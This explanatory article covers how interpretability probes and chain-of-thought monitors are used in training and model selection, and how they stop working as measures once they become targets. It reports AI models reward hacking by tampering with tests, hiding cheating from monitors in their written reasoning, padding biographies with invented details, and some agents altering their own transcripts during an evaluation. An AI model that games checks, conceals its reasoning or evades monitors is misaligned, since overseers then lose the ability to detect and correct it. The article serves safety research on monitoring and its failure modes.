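# Using Interpretability Detectors to Train or Select AI Models: How the Detectors Become Targets and What Guards Against It

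## How detectors read a model, and how their verdicts reach training

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Interpretability is the field that studies the computation inside such networks. It has produced detectors, which score a model or its output for unwanted properties such as lying, cheating or hallucination, usually from numbers that the network computes internally. A developer can use a detector only to monitor a model, or can also use its verdicts to decide which version of the model to keep, which examples to train it on, or how much reward to give an attempt. In those latter uses, the detector becomes part of the training process, and a model can do well in that process by passing the detector even when it behaves badly.

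### Activations and probes

A language model is a stack of layers. As the model processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list typically contains a few thousand numbers. No programmer assigned them meanings, but they carry information about the text, often in a form simple enough for a very small classifier, called a probe, to extract.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how a team at Google DeepMind built probes that recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The work starts from a set of texts with labels, 1 for an attack request and 0 for a harmless one. The team runs each text through the language model and saves the activations at one layer near the middle of the stack. Then it fits the probe to the saved numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

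score = σ(w · x̄ + b)

where x̄ is the activation list averaged over all tokens of the text, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means adjusting w and b until texts with label 1 score close to 1 and texts with label 0 score close to 0. The language model itself does not change. To get a yes-or-no verdict, the developer picks a threshold and flags every text that scores above it.

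Averaging can miss a harmful passage in a long text, because one passage barely changes the average. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tried probes that use the highest-scoring token instead, and these did better on long inputs. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a related problem during training. Their early probes, which averaged over the response or used only its last token, were so sensitive to length that they stopped working as the model's responses grew longer.

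The main advantage of probes is their low running cost. A second language model of similar size that reads everything the first one processes could double the cost of running the system. A probe needs only activations the model has already computed, and the best probes in the Gemini work matched or beat prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Their main weakness is that they can fail on text unlike their training examples. Kramár and colleagues found that probes fitted on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and their improved designs still did little against attackers who adapt to the probe.

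This weakness matters a lot for training because a developer rarely knows in advance how a model will misbehave. Wong and colleagues built two probes for a coding task on which a model can cheat. They trained the first on examples of that cheat collected from earlier training runs, and the second on general examples of deception unrelated to code. The first reached an AUROC of 0.983 and the second 0.84. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The general probe is more realistic because a developer can have it ready before the cheating starts.

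### True and false positives

An AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a detector in use has one threshold, which determines two rates. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of bad cases that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Wong and colleagues used their general deception probe at three thresholds and measured both rates on coding responses. Suppose that a model makes 1,000 attempts at coding tasks, and that 200 of them are cheats and 800 are honest. (The 200 is an assumption for the sake of the example; the rates are the measured ones.) The probe would then give these results:

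| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Cheats flagged, of 200 | Honest attempts flagged, of 800 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (0.85) | 13% | 0.8% | 26 | 6 | about 80% |
| Middle (0.48) | 51% | 9.6% | 102 | 77 | 57% |
| Loose (0.29) | 88% | 39.7% | 176 | 318 | 36% |

At the strict setting, most of the probe's flags are correct, but it misses 174 cheats. At the loose setting, it misses only 24 but also flags two in five honest attempts.

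Even with the same probe, the share of correct flags also depends on how common cheating is. Cheating may be rare early in training. If 20 of the 1,000 attempts were cheats, the middle threshold would flag about 10 cheats and 94 honest attempts, so nine in ten flags would be wrong.

A threshold set on one kind of data can also give a much higher false positive rate on another. Wong and colleagues set the middle and loose thresholds to give false positive rates of 5% and 10% on the deception data, but on code the rates were 9.6% and 39.7%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar problem with agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools. On one benchmark, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7 to 20.0%. One probe there had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 bad cases at the setting meant for 5% false alarms.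 Gao had required 40 bad cases in advance, and so labels that test too small to support firm conclusions. But *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents, reports a similar result. Its probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979, but caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs with the threshold set for 2% false positives and 18.9% at 1%. Readers therefore can't tell much from an AUROC alone about how many cases a detector would miss in use.

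### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

Most attempts to train with a detector take place in reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempt, and an algorithm changes the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. One sampled attempt is a rollout. A widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It has the model produce a group of rollouts for the same prompt and grades them on a curve. Each rollout receives an advantage:

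advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Rollouts that score above their group's average get positive advantages and those that score below it get negative ones, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains. The algorithm then makes the tokens in the better rollouts more probable and the tokens in the worse ones less probable, and it limits how much a single update can change these probabilities.

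In Wong and colleagues' coding experiment, each training step used 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and code that also passed all the tests earned a further 3.0. If 4 rollouts in a group pass and the other 12 only compile, the mean reward is 1.25, and the advantages are roughly +1.7 for each pass and −0.6 for each of the others. If all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. So only reward differences within a group matter, and a detector that changes the rewards of a few rollouts changes the advantages of all 16.

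Developers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over text the trained model writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable that text is under the trained model than under the starting model. GRPO in its original form subtracts this quantity, times a coefficient β, from the objective as a separate term and leaves the rewards unchanged. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats that as the standard version, and Wong and colleagues used it with β at 0.001. Some methods drop the term, including the one in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics. The KL penalty depends only on the probabilities of output tokens, so it penalizes strange text but does not directly penalize changes in the activations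 that a probe reads.

### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

A reward function, whether a program or a judge, can be wrong. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward without solving the task as its designers intended; *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls it cheating for short. In the coding experiment just described, a loophole let the model replace the official tests with its own. A rollout that did so earned the same 3.5 as a correct solution, and the GRPO calculation does not distinguish between the two. On the standard set of problems, all ten training runs without a detector ended in hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers of leading models have also begun to encounter reward hacking as they turn to reinforcement learning for tasks such as software development. Hu and colleagues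 review some evidence that a model which learns to hack rewards may go on to worse behaviour, such as deception and sabotage of research.

This is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives the popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Wong and colleagues saw this in a second experiment, where they had the model write short biographies and rewarded detail, factual correctness and writing quality, with double weight on detail. Over training, the detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 while correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The model had learned to fill its paragraphs with invented details, and its total reward nearly doubled.

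Not every proxy fails this badly. The 2024 paper on Goodhart's law works out a simple case in which the outcome depends on the errors. The measure is M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, choosing a high M still tends to bring a high G, though not as high as M suggests. If large errors are much more common than that, and their distribution has a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the very highest values of M, a higher M goes with a lower G. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of artificial agents, makes a similar distinction. In its "regressional" form of Goodhart's law, the proxy is merely imperfect, so the result is worse than the proxy suggests. In the "extremal" form, optimisation pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer exists, and weak optimisation may not reveal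 that this region is near.

For a detector, M is how innocent an output looks to it, and G is how innocent the output actually is. Validation usually measures the detector's errors on ordinary outputs, but training searches for unusual ones, so a few outputs that the detector badly misjudges can matter more than its average accuracy.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the best-known measurement of the effect in 2023, when they optimised models against a learned imitation of human judgement. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises that the score from this proxy kept rising while true performance peaked and then declined. The experiment measured "true" performance with a fixed reward model in place of human labels, which makes it tidy and somewhat artificial.

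### Why developers want these detectors

Catching reward hacking by reading outputs is slow. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), the evaluation group METR described how it looked for reward hacking in OpenAI's model o3. On some tasks, staff inspected runs with suspiciously high scores by hand. On tasks where scores could not reveal cheating, they had another model read the outputs and flag suspected cases. Both methods had a very high false positive rate.

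The scale has since grown. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), published in September, mentions a single investigation by Anthropic that covered 481 million transcripts. Goodfire tested three of the most capable open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of rollouts. The category is broad, though. It includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory against instructions, as well as tampering with a grader.

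Other tests give very different rates for other models. The security company Gray Swan ran 25 scenarios of its own and found hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, also reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less. These rates shouldn't be compared with Goodfire's, because the tasks and definitions differ. They do suggest that a high rate is avoidable, at least for the cheats a given test can detect.

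To build its detector, Goodfire averaged the model's activations over simple synthetic code examples with cheating and over examples without, then took the difference between the two averages. That difference is a direction in the space of activations, and texts vary in how far along it their activations lie. To find out what the direction represented, the researchers searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One was about computer makers who design processors to do well in speed tests, and it mentioned Goodhart's law. Another was about a program that hid information for itself inside an image. The direction therefore seems to relate to gaming a measure in general, not just to a quirk of the code examples. Whether the model "knows" that it cheats, in the title's wording, is a separate question, and Goodfire itself puts the word in quotation marks.

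Goodfire then built probes to detect the signal, and reports that they generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by chain-of-thought monitors, which are separate models that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The claim about missed cases matters most for a developer, because a detector that reads activations does not depend on the transcript being complete and accurate. Written reasoning can leave things out, and models may also tamper with the record. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, and some of the models involved tried to alter their own transcripts.

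Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Also, a comparison between probes and reasoning monitors is informative only at equal false positive rates, because any detector will catch cases that another misses if its threshold is loose enough.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tuned several versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, varying the share of training examples that contained reward hacking from none to all. It trained its monitor on only the two extreme versions and tested it on the intermediate ones, which had 5 to 90% hacking examples. This test is closer to the situation of a developer who has a partly corrupted model and does not know how corrupted it is.

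### From verdict to model

A developer with a detector that works tolerably well can use its verdicts in many ways. The list below orders these uses roughly from the least pressure on the model to the most, where pressure means how often a verdict influences the model and how much information each verdict passes on.

1. The developer only watches. Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini work like this: they score what users send in, and a high score can trigger a safeguard in that conversation. The verdict has no effect on the weights.

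2. Engineers repair the training environment. If many flags come from one task, the task may be impossible or its tests may be broken, and the engineers can fix it before training continues. Goodfire recommends this use. The model feels the detector only through the choice of tasks.

3. The developer discards a model that fails. The detector runs once, on a finished model, and passes on a single yes or no. (How much a pass is worth depends on how common bad models were to begin with.) A developer who keeps retraining until some model passes has moved on to the next route.

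4. The developer chooses among checkpoints, the saved versions that training leaves behind, or among several separately trained models, and keeps the one with the best score. Choosing one of 32 passes on at most five bits of information, since 2 to the fifth power is 32. No weight changes in response to the detector, but the surviving model may owe its place to the detector's errors.

5. The detector screens data. A developer can filter a dataset once, before training begins. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking in arithmetic puzzles, removed the hacks from the examples a model first learned from, and hacking then stayed near zero throughout the reinforcement learning that followed. A developer can also screen continuously, dropping flagged rollouts from each update. The model then learns nothing from a flagged attempt, while it still learns from every hack that the detector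 misses.

6. The detector labels preference data. Much training uses pairs of answers with a label for the better one. If a lie detector helps to decide the label, the model learns to produce the kind of answer that the detector favours, across thousands of comparisons.

7. A flag lowers the reward. Take the group of 16 rollouts from before, and suppose that two of its four passing solutions are hacks. With a penalty of 3.0 for a flag, both drop to a reward of 0.5, and their advantage falls from about +1.7 to about −0.4. A hack that escapes the flag keeps the full advantage of an honest solution. The penalty can be a fixed amount or can grow with the detector's score, and the graded version tells the model more, since it also rewards small reductions in the score. A run of the kind Wong and colleagues performed, with 256 rollouts in each of 400 steps, consults the detector about 100,000 times.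 Hu and colleagues warn that a monitor which is useful at the start of such a run may be blind to hacking by the end.

8. The developer trains directly through the detector. A probe is a mathematical function of the activations, so its score can go straight into the quantity that training minimises.

The last two routes both use the probe's score, but only training through the detector computes how a change in activations would change that score. Under a reward penalty, the score enters the update as a plain number that makes a whole rollout more or less likely. When training goes through a linear probe, the weight list w gives the change in score for a change in each activation, so every update pushes the activations along w in the direction that lowers the score. The easiest way to lower the score may then be to change the activations without changing the behaviour.

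*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compared putting detectors in the reward with putting them in the loss, using several kinds of detector and three training runs for each condition. With detectors in the reward, hacking stayed near zero in all three runs, both for a plain linear probe and for the detector the paper proposes. With detectors in the loss, most conditions eventually failed, though one variant kept hacking near zero in two of three runs. By step 720, every detector used in the loss failed to flag known examples of hacking at its original threshold, even in runs where the model hardly hacked. The paper suggests resetting the thresholds or updating the detectors during training, but tests neither.

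The order of the list is approximate. A mild penalty on rare flags may put less optimization pressure on the detector than repeatedly selecting checkpoints over many generations of models, and much depends on how the detector's errors are distributed.

A detector's verdicts can also reach training without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose a company runs a detector on live conversations only for monitoring, and its staff save the flagged samples as examples of bad behaviour. Some months later, another team uses those samples to train the next model or filters them out of a new dataset. The next model will tend to avoid the kinds of misbehaviour that the detector could catch, and a falling rate of flags will look like progress even if the kinds the detector missed have not become rarer.

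The closest documented cases concern written reasoning. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, reports that a technical error exposed the chain of thought (CoT) to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had meant to keep that reasoning out of training. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Opus 4.6 had also had a separate, smaller exposure before that. Redwood estimates that a person who knew what to look for could have caught the larger error by reading 100 random samples of what the reward function received.

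## The warning from training against written reasoning

Developers try to avoid basing rewards on a model's written reasoning largely because of an experiment OpenAI published in March 2025. Bowen Baker and colleagues reported it in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, and OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives a shorter account. Much of the case against training with any detector also comes from this experiment, although it did not involve activations.

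### The OpenAI experiment

OpenAI was training a reasoning model in the same class as its o1 and o3-mini. Such models learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length in writing before they act. For each task, the model received a partly finished code repository and instructions to make all the unit tests (short programs that check whether code works) pass. It alternated between writing out its reasoning and taking actions, such as viewing or editing a file. It could cheat by tampering with the tests.

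At first the researchers only monitored the model for cheating, by prompting another model, GPT-4o, to read its attempts and flag hacks. A monitor given both the model's actions and its reasoning caught nearly all the hacks that an actions-only monitor caught, and many more. The model often wrote out its plan to cheat, sometimes with the words "Let's hack". During the run, two hacks spread to nearly all the training environments. After the team noticed and fixed the bugs that allowed each hack, the hacking rate plummeted.

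In a further experiment, the researchers reduced the reward for any attempt whose reasoning the monitor flagged. The penalised model completed more tasks honestly than an unpenalised one and cheated less often. It still cheated, though, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. In one of OpenAI's examples, the unpenalised model writes that it will skip all the tests and then does so. The penalised model considers several places where a bug might be, then replaces a test's check with a line that does nothing.

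This outcome can arise without the model scheming against the monitor. An attempt is penalized only if the model both cheats and writes about it, so the model can avoid the penalty by dropping either one. On a hard task, it loses task reward if it stops cheating, but may lose nothing if it leaves out a sentence about the cheating. Across many rollouts of the same task, some will happen to describe the cheating less explicitly. Those keep their full reward, so training makes them more likely.

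A developer with only this monitor would have seen the flags disappear, which would also happen if the model had stopped cheating. OpenAI could tell the difference because it had some way to identify cheating apart from the monitor that set the penalty.

The experiment's design makes the result look somewhat worse than a careful developer might get. The monitor that penalised the model read only its reasoning, because the researchers wanted to study that kind of supervision in isolation. OpenAI says the hack with the emptied test was possible only because of this restriction. A monitor that also read the code edits could have caught it. OpenAI advised only against *strong* optimisation pressure on reasoning, and reported that light pressure can produce more capable and better-aligned models. It worried, though, that under light pressure a developer would find it hard to measure when the hiding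 begins.

OpenAI's post plots these results without stating rates, but Google has since published numbers for a similar measurement. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small existing training run that put direct pressure on the reasoning and was not part of any production model. Over the run, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model did not verbalise rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of these terms stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the decline.

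Suppose that hacks grew in line with those features, from 100 at the start to 126 at the end. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly stated ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A monitor that relied on open statements would have shown hacking falling by a tenth when it had really grown by a quarter. The effect is still milder than OpenAI's, since the model continued to state most of its hacks openly.

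### The most forbidden technique

*The Most Forbidden Technique* (Mowshowitz, 2025) turned OpenAI's finding into a general rule that developers may train on an AI's output, but never on the method that produced it or on what their techniques for analysing that method reveal. Mowshowitz argues that developers rely on these techniques to detect misbehaviour, and that training on them teaches the model to defeat them, so developers can no longer see what the model is doing where they most need to. The rule covers probes as well as reasoning monitors.

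Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the same argument in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the line with approval but defends such training under certain conditions.

The best argument for the rule is that a developer has many ways to reduce cheating, such as repairing the tests, but may have very few ways to discover it. Losing one of those few for a modest drop in cheating is a bad trade. But the rule is absolute, while the risk comes in degrees. Mowshowitz also calls the optimisation pressure from such techniques precious and advises using it wisely, which suggests limiting its use more than banning it. A detector has to affect decisions to be useful, and any effect on decisions creates some pressure. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought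 Monitorability*, point out that even using a monitor to find and patch loopholes might put evolutionary pressure on the reasoning across many training runs.

A July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues is the closest thing the field has to a common position. Its 41 authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They explain that written reasoning is informative because the reward during reinforcement learning depends on the final answer, and the reasoning matters only as a means to it. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training penalizes in outputs, such as an intent to misbehave.

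The paper gives two reasons why a model would write such things down. The first is necessity. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. A late layer can pass a result to an early layer only through a written token, so any sufficiently long chain of steps has to go through the text. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to. Propensity offers weaker protection, because a model can lose the habit without losing any ability. Tampering with a test file probably takes little reasoning, so the openness that OpenAI's penalty removed may have been mostly habit.

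Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers build evaluations of how monitorable their models' reasoning is, publish the results in system cards (the documents that accompany a new model), and consider the scores when deciding what to train and deploy. For example, if monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes much the same recommendations. Choosing checkpoints this way makes the monitorability score a target, although the pressure from an occasional choice is small.

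These recommendations are looser than Mowshowitz's rule. Korbak and colleagues would accept supervision of the reasoning if it greatly improved a model's alignment and made the reasoning only slightly harder to monitor. They warn that a firm commitment to preserve reasoning as it is now could rule out better safety methods. They take no position on whether users should see the reasoning. Showing it would let the public report problems, but would also tempt developers to train it to look safe. OpenAI suggests instead showing users a version that a separate model has summarised or cleaned up.

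### Spillover from outputs to reasoning

A developer who follows Mowshowitz's rule can still train on outputs. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that training on outputs can also make reasoning less revealing, an effect they call feedback spillover. In their experiments, a model earned a task reward T for a correct answer and received a penalty P (zero or negative) if its output showed some unwanted property. They ran the same check on the reasoning but never trained on the result.

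The way reinforcement learning assigns credit explains how a penalty on the output reaches the reasoning. In simplified form, when the model writes reasoning c and then output y, its weights move in the direction

(T + P) · ∇log π(c) + (T + P) · ∇log π(y | c)

Here π(c) is the probability that the model writes the reasoning c, π(y | c) is the probability that it then writes the output y, and ∇log of a probability is the direction of weight change that raises it fastest. The penalty P appears in both terms. In the term with π(c), it makes reasoning less probable if a penalised output followed. Reasoning that openly mentions a forbidden thing tends to lead to outputs that mention it too, so training discourages open reasoning. Drori and colleagues call this conditional spillover. In the term with π(y | c), the penalty acts only on how the model writes its outputs. But the model writes its reasoning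 with the same weights, so what it learns about outputs may generalise to its reasoning. This is parametric spillover.

Each mechanism suggests a remedy. "Reward targeting" removes P from the term with π(c), so training rewards the model's reasoning only for solving the task. "Mind & face" uses one model to write the reasoning and another, with no shared weights, to write the output.

In the clearest test, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had to solve a reasoning task and submit its answer through a script. The researchers randomised the answer, so the model could reliably find it only by reading the script. They penalised outputs that mentioned reading it, which they detected either by searching for the word "verifier" or by using another language model as a judge. Averaged over ten runs, the model kept submitting the correct answer nearly every time, but its reasoning mentioned reading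 the script less often. With both remedies in place, this spillover disappeared and the reward stayed high.

Results were less favourable when Qwen3-4B answered questions that came with a hint. The correct answer was again random, so a model that answered correctly must have used the hint. The penalty made the reasoning mention the hint much less often. Each remedy reduced the training reward, and using both brought it close to zero.

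In another task, Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and training penalised outputs that contained the fully expanded derivative. The expansion disappeared from the model's reasoning as well. A reader objected that the model had simply stopped writing out the expansion, and the researchers agreed that this was not obfuscation. The result does show that a penalty on outputs can change how a model reasons, though the change may be harmless.

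Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that the hack in the team's earlier note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025), was easy and probably needed little or no reasoning, and that with a single task the model could learn tricks specific to that task. The added environments partly address the second objection. The first remains, since Drori and colleagues accept earlier findings that models do not seem to hide reasoning they need for the task. Spillover, like OpenAI's penalty, seems to reduce only the reasoning that models write out of habit and do not need for the task.

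Even so, the result weakens any claim that a detector is safe because the model was never trained against it. Drori and colleagues suggest that existing models may already be affected by spillover, and they ask developers who cite readable reasoning as evidence of safety to explain what they did to address the problem.

### Accidental training on reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that they accidentally exposed models' written reasoning to the reward calculation during training. At Anthropic, one error affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. A smaller exposure affected Claude Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training, and Redwood Research also lists one for Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* argues that the Mythos error significantly reduces confidence that the model's reasoning reflects its intentions.

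OpenAI published more analysis with its disclosure. It built a system to detect training on reasoning, ran it over past training runs, and found that some graders (language models that read an attempt and help set its reward) had seen the reasoning of recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) mostly agrees and examines the evidence in detail.

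OpenAI found no easily measured difference in the graders' rewards when they could see the reasoning. OpenAI's monitorability score also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning. Nearly all of these had more affected samples than any of the released models, and the grading did not change the features of reasoning that OpenAI examined.

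Redwood's reviewer says that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for these measurements to detect. Two graders that cannot see the reasoning, and whose prompts differ slightly, might disagree in 3% of cases, so a 1% effect of seeing the reasoning would be indistinguishable from noise. The reviewer imagines a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and a grader that lowers its score only in those attempts. That would involve about 15 attempts in a million, though the review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake. Training could teach the model to stop mentioning such goals without changing the monitorability score. The reviewer argues that even this tiny share could exceed all the training in most published experiments on the question,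 because the total amount of training is so large.

The reviewer puts the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%. If it happened, a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a harmful act, because the model would have learned only to avoid mentioning its goals. But developers would lose early evidence of bad goals, and later models trained on this model's outputs could learn the same behavior. The reviewer also takes some of OpenAI's statements on trust and says the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected selective reporting.

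So neither company's accident is good evidence of whether small amounts of exposure are harmful. Redwood's reviewer thinks it is plausible that spillover, or training on earlier models' outputs, affects monitorability more than these accidents did.

### Less readable reasoning without direct pressure

A developer could avoid all of this and still end up with reasoning that reveals less. In late 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found no meaningful harm to monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale of the time. In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, and reported that models struggled to control it, but its view in November was more pessimistic.

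OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured two things that should affect monitorability: how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and controllability, which is how far a model can shape its written reasoning when it has a reason to. Models did more without written reasoning when their base model had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted ordinary text better, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on data from other models could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

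The two measures correspond fairly well to Korbak and colleagues' two reasons for thinking out loud. A model that can do more in its activations doesn't have to write as much, and a model that controls its reasoning better can depart from its habits more easily. Developers can avoid putting a monitor in the reward, but they can't avoid this cause, because better text prediction is the main thing they want from a base model. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and says that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond reasoning monitors.

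OpenAI's Astra may be an early example. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card, which reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. OpenAI denies having put direct pressure on the reasoning. According to press reports that draganover cites, Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. If so, it can carry out longer chains of steps before it has to write anything down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), who test leading models for the UK AI Security Institute before release, also find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

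This trend weakens one reason for Mowshowitz's rule, since keeping reasoning out of the reward helps less if the reasoning will become uninformative anyway. But developers will then depend more on detectors that read activations, which makes it more important not to make those detectors unreliable by training against them.

### From reasoning monitors to probes

Part of the lesson clearly applies to probes. Korbak and colleagues compare reasoning to activations because both can hold information that training punishes in outputs, as no reward acts on them directly. Adding a probe to the reward removes that protection from activations, just as adding OpenAI's monitor removed it from reasoning. Something like spillover is also possible, since training on outputs changes the weights that determine the activations a probe reads.

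The difference is what a developer can do after the detector fails. Suppose training has shifted the activations until a probe no longer separates cheats from honest attempts. If the model still computes something different when it cheats, that difference is somewhere in its activations. The developer can run labelled examples through the trained model and fit a new probe to the new activations, or try another layer, type of probe or set of examples. Linear probes take so little compute to fit that the developer can try dozens.

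A reasoning monitor reads only the model's written reasoning. Once the model stops writing down its plan, neither a more capable monitor nor a human reader can find the plan in that text. The developer then has to look at the model's actions or activations, or get the model to write its reasoning down again. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports that further training can partly restore the written reasoning.

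According to the commentary *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, Anthropic used tools that translate activations into words and found the model reasoning about what a grader was likely to check, although its written reasoning did not mention this. The example does not show whether the accidental exposure of the model's reasoning contributed to the omission, but it suggests that other tools can still detect computation missing from the text.

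However, to refit a probe, the developer needs examples of the current model's misbehaviour, labelled by something other than the failed probe. A program can label known cheats, such as replacing the tests. For a kind of cheating that nobody has noticed, there may be no labels, and the developer may not learn that the probe has failed. The information may also survive in a form too complicated for a simple probe to extract. A probe also gives only a score, whereas a reasoning monitor can point to a sentence that a person can read and judge.

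The two detectors also differ in how easily a model can evade them under a reward penalty. Leaving a sentence out of the reasoning is a small change in behaviour, and rollouts of the same task vary in how much reasoning they include, so reinforcement learning has plenty of variation to select from. A model does not write its activations the way it writes its reasoning. A reward penalty can only favour rollouts whose activations happened to score lower. Those scores may be lower because the text was different, because the model processed similar text differently, or because the model did not cheat.

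## Choosing among trained models by a detector's score

A developer who worries that a model will learn to evade the detector can keep the detector out of the reward and run it only on finished models. If a model fails, the developer discards it and trains another. Nothing in a training run then favours evasion over honesty. How far the developer can trust a model that passes depends largely on how the developer produces the next candidate after a failure.

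### Discarding failures and training again

Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, argued for this approach in March 2025 with a hypothetical example. A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intended. Only 10% of the ideas produce an aligned model. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

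Suppose the developer tries 1,000 ideas. Of the 100 aligned models, 90 pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass. A passing model therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. The same calculation in odds is

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass)

which here gives 1:9 × 9 = 1:1. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A test with a ratio of 1 provides no information.

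MacDermott then supposes that the developer instead trains the model with a penalty for failing the test. In the example, every misaligned model that fails has a close neighbour, with only slightly different weights, that is just as misaligned but passes. Training would tend to move to that neighbour, because that is the smallest change that removes the penalty. Nearly every model would then pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned would still be about 10%. MacDermott acknowledges that this 10% is a judgement about where training would lead, whereas the 50% follows mathematically from the assumptions.

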